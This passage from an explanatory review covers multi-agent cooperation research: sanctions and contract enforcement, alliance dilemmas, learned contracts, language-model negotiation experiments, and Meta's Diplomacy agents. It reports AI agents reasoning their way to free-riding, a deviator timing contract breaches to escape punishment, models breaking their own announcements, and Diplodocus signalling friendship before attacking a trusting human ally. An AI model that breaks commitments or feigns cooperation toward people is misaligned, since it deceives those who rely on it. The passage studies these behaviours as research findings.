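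If nobody ever broke a contract, punishers would never need to act, so they would do no worse and no better than players no longer willing to punish. The number of punishers could then fall by chance without anyone noticing, and a deviator that appeared later would meet little resistance.

Public goods games played by language models give some idea of whether agents would punish without a fixed rule that makes them do it. In these games, each player decides how much to contribute to a common pool that benefits the whole group. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), players chose each round whether to join a group with sanctions or one without. Members of the group with sanctions received extra tokens they could spend to reward or punish each other. According to the summary in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), traditional language models kept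 contributions at 69% to 94%, while reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, contributed only 27% to 63% and explicitly reasoned their way towards free-riding.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compared language models with people in a similar game. When players could pay to punish each other, people's contributions in the final round rose by about twelve tokens, while the language models' contributions fell by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, depending on the size of the model. The amount of punishment a model received in one round had almost no relation to the amount it gave in the next, so the models did not seem to be retaliating.

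These games have no contracts, and a player who contributes little may not have promised anything. The results still suggest that developers can't assume agents given the power to punish will use it as DeepMind's agents do, and DeepMind's result depends on agents that are certain to retaliate.

### Comparison with the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Kramár and colleagues took the idea for their defensive agents from research on the evolution of cooperation, in particular a 1981 article by the political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton. Through mathematical analysis and computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Axelrod found that cooperation based on reciprocity can arise among egoists and remain stable "provided the shadow of the future is long enough", as he later wrote in *Citation Classic Commentary* (Axelrod, 1992).

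In a simple version that illustrates the condition, two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. After each round, they play another with probability *w*.

Suppose both players follow a rule like the Binary Negotiator's. They cooperate until the other defects, and then defect forever. Cooperating throughout is worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + …, which equals 3/(1 − *w*). A player who defects at once gets 5, and then 1 on every later round, which is worth 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*) in total. Cooperation is at least as good if

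3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *w* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*, or *w* ≥ ½. If another round is at least as likely as not, neither player can gain by defecting first. The punishment is also stable. Defecting is the best reply to someone who will always defect, so the players sacrifice nothing by carrying out the threat.

In Diplomacy, the gain from cheating and the time left for retaliation change from turn to turn. An early French attack on Munich might gain one supply centre and leave Germany a hundred turns to retaliate. Near the end, the same attack might win the game and leave Germany no turn on which to punish it. The partner's strength also changes. A player in the prisoner's dilemma can always retaliate by defecting, but Germany with one army left can do little to France.

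The Learned Deviator's two thresholds respond to these changes. It waits for a turn when cheating gains it more than usual and retaliation is less of a threat. A sanctioning population can therefore deter it for most of the game but fail to do so at the end.

The failure could also spread backwards. If two players know which round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma will be the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it. Since both will defect in the last round whatever happens, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. People don't behave quite like this. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) used a meta-analysis and a new experiment to show that the details of the game strongly affect how much people cooperate at first, which this reasoning does not predict. It also describes the earlier evidence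 on whether people cooperate less with experience as inconclusive.

DeepMind's experiments don't show whether cooperation would break down among its agents, because only one player could adapt. The six Sanctioning Agents did not account for the possibility that a partner that had kept its agreements for 80 turns might attack on the next. If they had learned to predict such an attack, they might have prepared for it or attacked first, and the Learned Deviator would then have had a reason to attack even earlier.

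### Repeated games, reputation and courts

Kramár and colleagues suggest, but did not test, several ways to make cooperation more stable. The simplest is for the same agents to play many games against each other and remember what happened. A player that broke a contract on the last turn of one game could then lose allies in the next. The gain from cheating in DeepMind's experiments was small enough for this to work. If the Learned Deviator broke contracts in one game out of ten, it gained only about two percentage points in each of those games. If the other players' distrust then lowered its chance of winning the next game by three points, it would lose more than it gained.

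Memory is less useful if players rarely meet again, unless they can also learn how a stranger has treated others. DeepMind's agents don't consider how a player has treated others, even within a single game. When France breaks a contract with Germany, Italy can see the French orders but goes on trusting France. If Italy stopped trusting France too, a deviator could no longer betray one partner and keep the trust of the rest. Italy would need to know what France had promised Germany, so the contracts would have to become public at some point.

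In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021), Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents that could see every act of punishment in their group but otherwise learned separately. The researchers wanted useful social norms to emerge from this shared information without a central authority imposing them. Kramár and colleagues' agents, by contrast, start with a fixed rule about what deserves punishment and apply it only on their own behalf.

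A reputation also has to stay attached to the right agent. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a survey of the field, lists verifying agents' identities among the tasks of a reputation system. An agent that could return under a new name after each betrayal would have little reason to protect its reputation.

Another solution is to have courts carry out the punishment instead of the victims. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models both kinds of punishment among companies racing to develop AI. Companies can promise each other to work safely, and those that break the promise may be slowed down as a penalty. A competitor that imposes the penalty also loses some of its own speed, but it loses nothing if an outside institution imposes it. In the example with the German attack, a court would take the eight points from France and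 spare Germany its one-point loss.

Perfect enforcement was easy in DeepMind's experiments with binding contracts, because the contracts were formal and the rules of the game determined exactly which moves each contract allowed. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* notes that smart contracts, agreements that a computer program carries out automatically, could enforce some commitments without a central authority.

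Promises in ordinary language are harder to enforce, because someone has to decide what they mean. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) uses a language model as the judge. In one version of its trading game, two other models negotiate freely before they move, and the program keeps the whole conversation instead of turning it into a formal contract. On every later turn, the judge reads the conversation and decides whether a proposed move falls under the agreement. Researchers can then study how often enforcement fails because the players left their agreement vague.

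## Agents that learn which commitments to make

DeepMind's Diplomacy negotiators find deals by search, using networks whose training ended before the agents made any contracts. In other experiments, agents learn from experience what to offer, whom to sign with and whether to keep an agreement. These experiments all use much smaller games than Diplomacy, and in nearly all of them a program enforces the agreement.

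### Why forming an alliance is a dilemma

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues studied alliances in games with three players and two moves in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020), two years before DeepMind published its Diplomacy negotiators. They showed that two players who would both gain from an alliance can each have a reason to stay out of it.

In one of these games, Matching, each of the three players chooses heads or tails. If all three choose the same side, each gets a third of a point. Otherwise, the odd one out gets nothing and the other two get half a point each. If C always chooses heads, A and B can both choose tails and leave C with nothing. The table shows A's payoff followed by B's.

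| | B chooses tails | B chooses heads |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses tails | ½, ½ | 0, ½ |
| A chooses heads | ½, 0 | ⅓, ⅓ |

Both players get more from the alliance than from choosing heads together, but A gets nothing if it chooses tails alone. If B chooses tails with probability *y*, tails is worth *y*/2 to A on average and heads is worth *y*/2 + (1 − *y*)/3. Heads is better unless B is certain to choose tails. Hughes and colleagues simulated two players who gradually shift towards the choice with the higher average reward. Unless they started in a perfect alliance, both ended up choosing heads.

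In Matching, A stays out of the alliance for fear of being left alone. In Odd One Out, the problem is greed. A player who chooses differently from the other two takes the whole point, and the players again get a third each if all three choose the same side. If C always chooses heads and B chooses heads with probability *m*, A expects *m*/3 from heads and *m* from tails. B has the same incentive to choose tails. Both drift towards tails, so C becomes the odd one out and A and B get nothing. If both had chosen heads three quarters of the time, they would have averaged three eighths of a point each.

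A two-player game is a social dilemma if both players prefer cooperating together to defecting together or cooperating alone, but greed or fear gives them a reason to defect. Hughes and colleagues call it an alliance dilemma when two players in a larger zero-sum game face a social dilemma because of how the others are playing. They generated 1,000 random games of the same type as Matching and tried 11 fixed strategies for the third player in each. In 54% of the games, at least one of these strategies put the other two in an alliance dilemma. The games are too simple to show how often alliance dilemmas arise in Diplomacy, but the problem is clearly not limited to a few specially chosen examples.

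### What a contract changes

Hughes and colleagues then trained neural networks on a longer game called Gifting. Three players each start with five chips of their own colour. On each turn, a player either gives one of its own chips to another player or throws one away. When the original piles are empty, whoever has received the most chips wins one point, and players who tie for first place share the point.

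If all three players throw away all their chips, they tie and get a third of a point each. If Red and Blue give each other a chip and nobody else receives any, they get half a point each. But if Red gives first and Blue doesn't give one back, Blue gets the whole point and Red gets nothing. Giving a chip away never adds to the giver's own pile, so if the other two throw everything away, a player can't gain by doing something else.

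Three agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning soon stopped giving chips and ended up in a three-way tie. Hughes and colleagues then replaced one agent with a simple program that copied the actions of one of the other two. The copied agent learned to give chips to the program, and the two shared the point. Agents trained this way could therefore learn to benefit from exchange when a partner was sure to reciprocate, but three of them together didn't learn to reciprocate.

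Hughes and colleagues let the agents offer each other contracts. At each step, an agent can name a partner, an action for itself and an action for the partner, or make no offer. If two agents make matching offers, they have a contract, and the program allows them only the promised actions. Each agent's network has one output for moves and another for contract offers, and the agent learns both from its results in the game.

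The three agents always played for one point, so contracts could only change who shared it. When two agents could sign contracts and the third could not, the two consistently shared the point and left the third with nothing. When all three could sign, they competed for partners, and each agent's reward fluctuated during training. They threw away fewer chips and signed more contracts. In 50 games after training, agents that signed more contracts tended to finish with more chips.

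In a second version, agents could break their contracts. After signing, an agent had six steps to carry out the promised action, and lost one point if it failed. This made learning harder because agents act almost at random early in training, so they often break contracts and lose points. They learn to avoid the penalty by never signing, and may do so before they have learned to play well enough to keep a contract.

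Hughes and colleagues dealt with this by making the agents sign some contracts during training. Whenever two agents were free, the program picked a random contract and made each of them offer it with at least 50% probability. The agents first learned to sign contracts to throw chips away, and later contracts to exchange them. In test games, where nothing forced them to sign, two agents usually shared the point. They exchanged fewer chips than under the unbreakable contracts, probably because they didn't always keep their promises.

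### Dividing the gains

Allies in Gifting always share the prize equally. In *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bachrach, Everett and colleagues, 2020), also from DeepMind, agents had to agree on how to divide the reward for a task. No agent could complete the task alone, but several different teams could, and only the first team to reach an agreement got the reward.

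Bachrach and colleagues compared the agents' shares with the Shapley value, a standard measure of what each player contributes. They explain it with a 100-seat parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties can form a government, so the small party is as useful a partner as either large one.

To calculate the Shapley value, imagine the parties joining a government one at a time, in every possible order. In each order, one party is pivotal, meaning that its arrival turns a losing group into a winning one. If *n* players compete for one reward, a player's Shapley value is

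φ = (number of orders in which the player is pivotal) / *n*!,

where *n*! is the number of possible orders. Three parties can arrive in six orders. The second to arrive is always pivotal, and each party arrives second in two of the six, so each has a value of one third. In games where teams can earn different amounts, the Shapley value is the average amount that a player adds on arrival.

The Shapley value is the only way to divide the whole reward that meets three conditions. Interchangeable players get equal shares. A player that adds nothing to any team gets nothing. If the same players play two games, each player's share of the combined reward is the sum of its shares in the two games.

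These conditions describe a fair division, but self-interested agents may not arrive at one. In another example, two players have two units of a resource each, three have one unit each, and the task needs five. The Shapley value gives each larger player 30% of the reward and each smaller one 13.3%. Bachrach and colleagues also calculated an equilibrium for a version with ten rounds of offers. In the last round, any player would accept a tiny share rather than get nothing, so whoever makes the offer can keep almost everything. Working backwards, they found that each larger player could expect 31.5% on average and each smaller one 12.4%, close to the Shapley values but slightly less equal.

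Five agents learned to bargain by playing 500,000 games with varying resources. In each round of the simpler version, the program picked one agent at random to propose a team and a division of the reward. The deal took effect only if every invited agent accepted. If any of them refused, the game either went to another round or ended with no reward for anyone.

On average, the agents' shares were close to their Shapley values. When some players were much stronger than others, the strong ones got more than the others but less than their Shapley values. Difficulty in judging strength doesn't explain this, because a small network could learn to calculate the Shapley values accurately, and giving these values to the agents didn't change the pattern. Bachrach and colleagues suggest that the cause is how the agents learn, since each has to adapt to four others that are also changing.

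The agents also did better than simple hand-written programs. A learning agent got about 20% of the reward on average. A program that divided rewards in proportion to resources got 17.8% when it took one agent's place, and one that used Shapley values got 18.5%. But these programs were weak opponents, since they accepted an offer only half the time when it exactly matched the share they had calculated as fair.

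In a second version, the agents moved around a grid and could form a team only with others standing in the same area. The agent with the most resources got a much smaller share if it started far from these areas, because the others could make a deal before it arrived. The Shapley value doesn't reflect this, since it depends only on which teams could succeed.

In both versions, the program distributed the agreed shares and ended the game as soon as a team reached a deal. Agents could refuse any offer, but they could not break an agreement.

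### Paying for cooperation

An agent will sign a contract about actions only if it expects to benefit from the actions themselves. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell point out in *Get It in Writing* (2022) that this rules out some useful agreements. In the game Cleanup, agents earn points by eating apples, which grow only if someone cleans a nearby river. Cleaning earns nothing, so an agent would not agree to clean while another ate all the apples.

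Their contracts specify payments instead. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player loses 1 point if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player loses 3 and the other loses nothing. Suppose the players sign a contract that makes a defector pay the other player 1.5 points. A player facing a cooperator now loses 1 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. A player facing a defector loses 1.5 by cooperating, but still loses 2 by defecting because the two payments cancel out. Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does, so both players have reason to sign and then to cooperate.

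Any player can veto a contract, in which case the original game goes ahead. After signing, players can still choose any action, even one that requires them to pay, but they can't break the contract because the program makes the payments automatically.

Christoffersen and colleagues proved that if one player makes the proposals and can choose from a wide enough range of contracts, every equilibrium that doesn't rely on empty threats gives the group the highest possible total reward. The proposer keeps all the gain, since it can offer the others just enough to make them accept. The result may not hold if more than one player can make proposals, because a player might then wait for a better deal.

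In experiments with two, four and eight agents, contracts led to full cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In Cleanup with four or eight agents, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had trouble finding good contracts. Christoffersen and colleagues got better results by first training the agents to play under randomly chosen contracts, and then training them to propose and accept contracts. The researchers designed the form of each contract by hand, such as a payment for each piece of rubbish removed, and the agents chose the amount.

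*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* tested this method in the prisoner's dilemma without such hand-designed contracts, and the agents ended up defecting. The paper's own method uses no payments. Each agent proposes an action for itself, sees what the others have proposed, and decides whether to commit. If all of them commit, the program carries out all the proposed actions. If any agent refuses, they are all free to act independently.

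Agents trained in this way take into account how a proposal affects the other players' willingness to commit. In one variant, training also penalises proposals that would leave any player worse off than acting independently would. The agents learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and to defect when a partner proposed defecting. In a game where players contribute to a common fund, groups of up to ten agreed on a joint plan more than 99% of the time.

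In another experiment, one player could give up 1 point so that the other gained 2. No agreement about a single round could benefit both, but two players who took turns would each gain 1 point every two rounds. The agents learned to take turns when they could commit to several rounds at once, which DeepMind's Diplomacy contracts don't allow.

### Many partners and permanent commitments

Learning becomes harder when agents must build an agreement from many small deals. In *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026), players negotiate in pairs, one pair at a time. A player can reject any offer, but the program prevents players from withdrawing commitments. Players receive rewards only at the end, and some goals count only if players have made all the required commitments.

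In the larger random games, ten players could make five commitments each. Benac and colleagues compared the players' total reward under each method with their total without negotiation. In games with balanced but strongly conflicting interests, a simple planner that judged each deal by its immediate effect raised the total by 7.6 points, while two learning methods lowered it by 44.7 and 46.0 points.

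These averages are uncertain, with standard errors of about 6 points for the planner and 26 for the learners. The planner knew the exact value of every outcome, while the learners had to work it out from the final rewards of their games. The comparison therefore shows how hard it is to learn the value of an early commitment, not that planning is always better. No planner was best in every type of game. One that assumed good outcomes would happen anyway avoided harmful deals, but turned down useful ones in games where most goals were beneficial.

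### Contracts between language models

Language models can negotiate without first learning a game from scratch. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. The models consistently defected when they played a game only once and without help.

Tewolde and colleagues then compared four ways of supporting cooperation: repeating the game with the same partner, showing players each other's past behaviour, letting a mediator act for them, and letting them sign contracts with payments. Contracts and mediators worked best. Repetition worked much less well when partners changed. Players could still choose any action from the original game, so they didn't have to use a mediator, but the program made any payments required by a contract they had signed. In a simulation where more successful models became more common,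 cooperation increased.

The models in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* write the terms of their own contracts. Two players cross a board of coloured squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each step. Players score 20 points for reaching the goal plus 5 for each chip they have left, but nothing if they don't reach it. On some boards, one player can reach the goal alone and the second needs the first's help. The second player could promise 10 of its points for a chip that is worth only 5 to the first.

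The players have eight turns to agree, and play without a contract if they fail. In two versions, a language model turns their agreement into a short program that both must accept. The program then transfers the promised chips or points automatically. A player who has promised a chip but no longer has it scores zero for the whole game. Self-negotiated contracts could produce better joint results than ordinary trading, but each model played only against a copy of itself, so the experiments don't show whether different models would agree on terms.

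In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied commitments that nobody enforces. Models privately planned an action, announced one publicly and then acted, over ten rounds of six games. Some models treated announcements as binding, while others treated them as non-binding. This difference gave some models higher payoffs from the first round, and the gap lasted through all ten. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break almost every announcement in another.

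### From small games to Diplomacy

The alliance dilemma also arises in Diplomacy. When Germany supports a French attack, it is like a player giving away a chip in Gifting, since France may never return the favour. That risk may help explain why self-play made DipNet's support for foreign units less effective. Learning alone didn't produce reciprocity in Gifting, and the reward for returning a favour is even harder to detect in a game with seven players and many more moves.

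Every outcome in Diplomacy has the same total reward, so one player can gain only at another's expense. Contracts that need everyone's consent would therefore be useless for gaining an advantage, because the loser would refuse. Payments wouldn't solve this, because the winners' gains could only just cover the losers' losses. The proof by Christoffersen and colleagues isn't useful here either, because the total reward is fixed. To gain an advantage, Diplomacy players need contracts that leave someone out, like those in Gifting.

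But the method from Gifting would not work directly with contracts that specify every order. Players in Gifting have three possible actions, so a pair has at most nine contracts to choose from, and the two agents will sometimes make the same offer by chance. If France and Germany each considered only 1,000 sets of orders, they would have a million possible contracts, and their offers would almost never match by chance. DeepMind's negotiators avoid this problem by searching for deals and then choosing among the offers.

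Peace contracts are simpler because each pair of players has only one. An agent therefore makes six yes-or-no decisions each turn, few enough for a network to learn directly. None of these experiments tested this in Diplomacy. The agents would still have to learn the value of peace from a result that might come a hundred turns later, and the learners in Benac and colleagues' experiments did badly with delayed rewards in a much smaller game.

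Enforcement is a bigger obstacle. Even where Hughes and colleagues let agents break contracts, the fine of one point was larger than the half point an agent could gain by betraying its ally and winning alone. The program imposed this fine automatically, whereas a victim in Diplomacy has to punish the betrayer itself and weaken its own position to do so. Agents that start learning without an enforcer might also give up on contracts before any of them learns to keep one.

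## Meta's agents without communication

While DeepMind was training its silent agents, researchers at Meta (then called Facebook) were working on the same No-press game. They built SearchBot, DORA and Diplodocus between 2020 and 2022 and tested all three against people.

### SearchBot

SearchBot, the agent Gray and colleagues presented in 2020, starts from a network they call the blueprint, which imitates human players. The blueprint learned from 46,148 games that people played on webdiplomacy.net, and copied only players with above-average ratings.

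On each turn, SearchBot uses the blueprint to find the most likely sets of orders for every player, usually up to five sets per unit the player has. It treats the turn as a small game in which each player picks one of these sets. To judge an outcome, it plays the game forward two or three turns using the blueprint, and a value network then estimates each player's expected score. SearchBot looks for an equilibrium, so its forecast of Germany's orders, for example, accounts for how Germany might respond to what France might do. DeepMind's Sampled Best Response instead looks for the best reply to a fixed forecast.

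The program finds the equilibrium by regret matching, in which it simulates the same turn many times. After each round, it calculates how much better or worse each action would have done than the player's current mix of actions, and adds the difference to a running total, called the player's regret for that action. In the next round, the player chooses among the actions with positive regret, in proportion to their totals. If no action has positive regret, the player chooses at random.

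In one example, an Italian fleet can guard either Naples or Tunis from a Turkish fleet. Italy gets one point if it keeps both centres, and Turkey gets one if it captures a centre. In the first round, both choose at random with equal odds, and Italy guards Naples while Turkey attacks Tunis. Against that attack, guarding Tunis would have earned Italy one point and guarding Naples none, while its even mix was worth half a point, so its regret is +½ for Tunis and −½ for Naples. Turkey's regrets are the same. Both therefore choose Tunis in the second round, and the attack fails. Attacking Naples would have earned Turkey a point, so its regret for Naples rises from −½ to +½, level with Tunis, and in the third round it chooses between them with equal odds. Over many rounds, each side's average play approaches an even split between the two centres, which is the equilibrium of this game.

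With seven players, regret matching guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium, the weaker condition that is also the target of DeepMind's fictitious play. SearchBot ran it for 256 to 4,096 rounds, which took between two and twenty minutes a turn. The resulting play could differ a lot from human habit. In one example of France's opening turn, the blueprint gave its most likely set of orders a probability of 43% and another set 9%. After the search, those probabilities were 7% and 92%.

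Gray and colleagues compared SearchBot with BRBot, which plays the best response to the blueprint. Meta's papers usually score a game without a winner by squaring each player's number of supply centres and dividing by the sum of the squares, so players with 15, 10 and 9 centres get 55%, 25% and 20%. One BRBot scored 69.3% against six blueprint players, and one SearchBot scored 52.7%. But one SearchBot scored 17.2% against six BRBots, while one BRBot scored 11.1% against six SearchBots. The best response does better against opponents it can predict, but SearchBot's equilibrium strategy does better when the opponents also search.

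SearchBot then played 116 anonymous games on webdiplomacy.net. It won 16, drew 43 and lost 57. Its average score was 26.6%, with a standard error of 3.2 points, which is almost twice an equal share among seven players. It ranked 17th of 901 No-press players under a rating system that accounts for opponents' strength. Gray and colleagues fixed bugs and updated the model during the three months of games, so the rating covers several versions of SearchBot.

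Gray and colleagues also invited Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, the top two finishers at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention, to look for weaknesses. They played 35 games, with one person against six copies of each agent. They scored 39.1% against DipNet, 22.5% against the blueprint and 5.7% against SearchBot, where they scored only when playing France. The sample is small, and six copies of one agent may coordinate unusually well, which would hurt any outsider.

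SearchBot was weakest late in the game. When one player was about to win, it sometimes kept attacking the neighbours whose help it needed to stop that player. Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion, reviewed seven of its games. He gave ten out of ten to a win as England, but two out of ten to a game as France in which SearchBot kept attacking Germany and let someone else win. Gray and colleagues suggest that its short list of candidate orders may have contained nothing that could prevent the loss. The network's input is also limited to the position and the most recent orders, so it may not predict how players will respond to an attack.

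### DORA and learning without people

All of SearchBot's candidate moves came from a network trained on human games. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested how far an agent could get without human data. Their agent, DORA, starts with random networks and plays against itself. On each turn, it uses regret matching to compute an equilibrium. The policy network learns to propose the equilibrium moves, and the value network learns to predict their value.

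A network that starts with random weights may never propose a good combination of orders. In one test game, a French army had reached Tyrolia, next to Austria's supply centres. Austria had more than four million legal sets of orders, and only two would drive the army out. Human players quickly saw this, but the agent did not consider either set and rated France as safe.

To find such moves, DORA takes orders that look good and makes many variants by changing the orders of a few neighbouring units. It adds the variant that does best against the current equilibrium to its list of candidates, then recomputes the equilibrium. After training with this method, the final agent found the Austrian reply by itself.

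Bakhtin and colleagues first tested DORA on a popular two-player version, France against Austria, which uses the full map. Five leading players, including the top-ranked one, played 26 games against it and could practise as much as they liked beforehand. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73% as France, the harder side. Its overall score was 87%, or 78% after adjusting for luck in its own random choices. It was clearly better than the best human players, although an agent trained to exploit it beat it in about nine games out of ten.

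The seven-player results were very different. The table shows the average scores of one agent against six of another kind. The "human-start" agent learned by a method similar to DORA's but began with networks that imitate people.

| Single agent | Six DipNets | Six SearchBots | Six DORAs | Six human-start agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
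| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Human-start | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

A single SearchBot did terribly among DORAs, but a single DORA also scored less than an equal share among SearchBots. This is unlikely to be only because DORA played the seven-player game less well than the two-player one, since separately trained versions of DORA also did badly against each other. Bakhtin and colleagues trained DORA a second time, starting from different random numbers. One agent from the first run scored 7.5% against six from the second, and one from the second scored 3.2% against six from the first. If the two agents had differed only in strength, the stronger one should have scored more than an equal share, 14.3%, but both scored less because they were poor partners for each other.

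Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this to the need for matching orders. In the Belgium example, England might learn in one training run to attack with German support, while in the other Germany might learn to attack with English support. Either convention works among players who share it, but an England from one run and a Germany from the other would never match their orders. An agent can therefore be very strong among copies of itself but a bad ally to people, whose conventions it has never learned.

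Starting from human play helped, but the advantage shrank as self-play continued. The human-start agent scored 36.3% against six SearchBots after 50,000 training updates and 28.4% after 300,000. In this version, the network that proposed moves during training was based on human play and stayed fixed. When Bakhtin and colleagues updated that network during self-play too, the score after 300,000 updates was only 18.6%. DeepMind had seen a similar effect among DipNets when its agents drew all their candidate moves from the newest network.

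### piKL

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, found a way to look for strong moves without straying far from human ones. In their method, piKL, each player has an anchor policy τ, a network that imitates people. The player chooses its own policy π to maximise

*u*(π) − λ*D*(π‖τ),

where *u*(π) is the expected value of playing π against the others. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π departs from τ:

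*D*(π‖τ) = sum of π(*a*) log(π(*a*)/τ(*a*)) over all actions *a*.

It is zero if the two policies are the same, and large if π often chooses actions that people almost never choose. The number λ sets how heavily π is penalized for departing from human play.

The program again simulates the turn many times. In each round, it makes the probability of an action proportional to

exp[(*Q*(*a*) + λ log τ(*a*)) / (κ + λ)].

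*Q*(*a*) is the average value the action would have had in the rounds so far. The temperature κ keeps early choices varied and shrinks towards zero over the rounds. Once it is negligible, the expression becomes τ(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ), so the player multiplies the human probability of each action by a factor that grows with the action's value.

Suppose France has an army next to Munich and can either support Germany or attack it. In this position, people support Germany 80% of the time and attack 20% of the time. Supporting is worth 0.17 to France and attacking 0.20. These values are invented, and in a real search they would shift as the other players changed their own choices. The odds of attacking rather than supporting are

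(0.20/0.80) × exp(0.03/λ).

| λ | France attacks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 25% |
| 0.01 | 83% |
| 0.001 | almost always |

France plays like a person when λ is large and takes the better move when λ is small. The penalty matters most for moves that people hardly ever make. If people attacked only once in a million times, France would attack about once in 50,000 times at λ = 0.01, despite the same gain of 0.03. A small advantage therefore can't establish a convention foreign to people at λ = 0.01, though it still could at λ = 0.001.

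Jacob and colleagues tested how well different versions predicted people's orders in 226 No-press games. With λ at 0.1, piKL was about as accurate as the imitation network and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of that network. With λ at 0.001, a mild penalty for departing from human play, piKL beat search without the penalty by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy. DORA predicted only 29.1% of people's orders.

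The same idea works in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players must understand each other's hints. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) keeps the human anchor fixed throughout training so that the final policy doesn't drift from human conventions.

### Diplodocus

In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) replaced regret matching with piKL in DORA's training method. The new agent, Diplodocus, starts with networks trained on human play, and its anchor policy never changes.

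Diplodocus also uses different values of λ for itself and for others. When it computes the equilibrium for a turn, it allows every player's λ to range from 0.0001 (playing almost purely to win) to 0.1 (staying close to human habits). It then picks its own orders with λ at 0.0001, which gives a strong reply to roughly human play from the others. On the first turn it uses a larger λ, which makes its openings more varied and more human.

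Bakhtin and colleagues also tried a simpler approach, training a new version of BRBot as a best response to the imitation network. But the imitation network makes more bad mistakes than people do, so an agent that trains only against it can come to rely on mistakes that people won't make.

Meta's researchers compared four agents in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, all anonymous. The people knew that one player was a program but not which. They earned an hourly wage whatever their results, which gave them less reason to collude. Turns lasted five minutes, and games ended at random from the game year 1909 onwards, although the contractor running the tournament stopped many of the first 80 or so too early. Diplodocus-High was trained with higher values of λ than the other version, Diplodocus-Low. The ranking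 covers the 43 participants, including the agents, who played at least five games, and adjusts for the strength of their opponents and the powers they played.

| Player | Games | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Best-ranked person | 13 | 25% ± 6 | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

The standard errors are too large to conclude that Diplodocus was better than the best people, or even better than BRBot. Bakhtin and colleagues claim only that it played at least at the level of the experts in this group. DORA's method had beaten the best players in the two-player game, but here it produced a slightly below-average player, which confirms with real people what the games against SearchBot had suggested.

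Three expert players then judged the agents from their games without knowing which was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and the one they would most like to work with. Two preferred Diplodocus-Low, which the third called "very weak". Their remarks on DORA were more consistent. One wrote that it tried to cooperate but misjudged what people would do and did not allow for their wish to take revenge. As Turkey, it repeatedly seemed to expect that Russia would not attack. The same expert criticised BRBot for signalling friendship to every other player at once, which told none of them anything.

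### An expert's experience of Diplodocus

Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, describes his games against Diplodocus in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of firsthand accounts by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026). He also co-wrote *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues), Meta's paper on Cicero, so he is not an outside observer. Cicero uses piKL to plan the moves it negotiates about.

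As Germany, which people usually play with armies, Diplodocus built fleets and went for Scandinavia, leaving its border with France weak. Most French players could have attacked but didn't, because they saw no threat in German fleets. In another game, as England, it gave up its entire homeland, and with it any chance of building new units, to take land that was easier to defend. It later won its homeland back and finished in a very strong position.

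Zijlstra also tried to ally with Diplodocus when he was playing Austria and it was playing Italy. Diplodocus moved into one of his home centres, which players usually treat as an act of war, but then built two fleets and kept supporting his units in holding their positions when they needed no help. He took this as an offer of friendship, began cooperating and left himself slightly exposed. Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

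The account doesn't establish that this was a planned deception, though the effect on Zijlstra was the same as if Diplodocus had planned the attack from the start. Diplodocus searches only one turn ahead, and one of the three experts noticed that Diplodocus-Low seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn. An agent that makes friendly moves because people make them in such positions, and attacks once an attack is worth more, would have behaved the same way.

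He has since changed his own play, and when under attack he heads for safe regions such as Scandinavia and Iberia instead of defending his home centres at all costs. He still won't copy the German opening, although he suspects it would raise his average score: "I hate the idea that I could be throwing away a game". Dharna and colleagues suggest a general reason for the difference. The agent learned to maximise its expected score, while people give extra weight to the worst that could happen.

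### Comparison with DeepMind's agent

DeepMind's FPPI-2 also used an imitation network to suggest moves, but its method did not favour the more human ones among them. Diplodocus penalises unusual moves throughout training and play.

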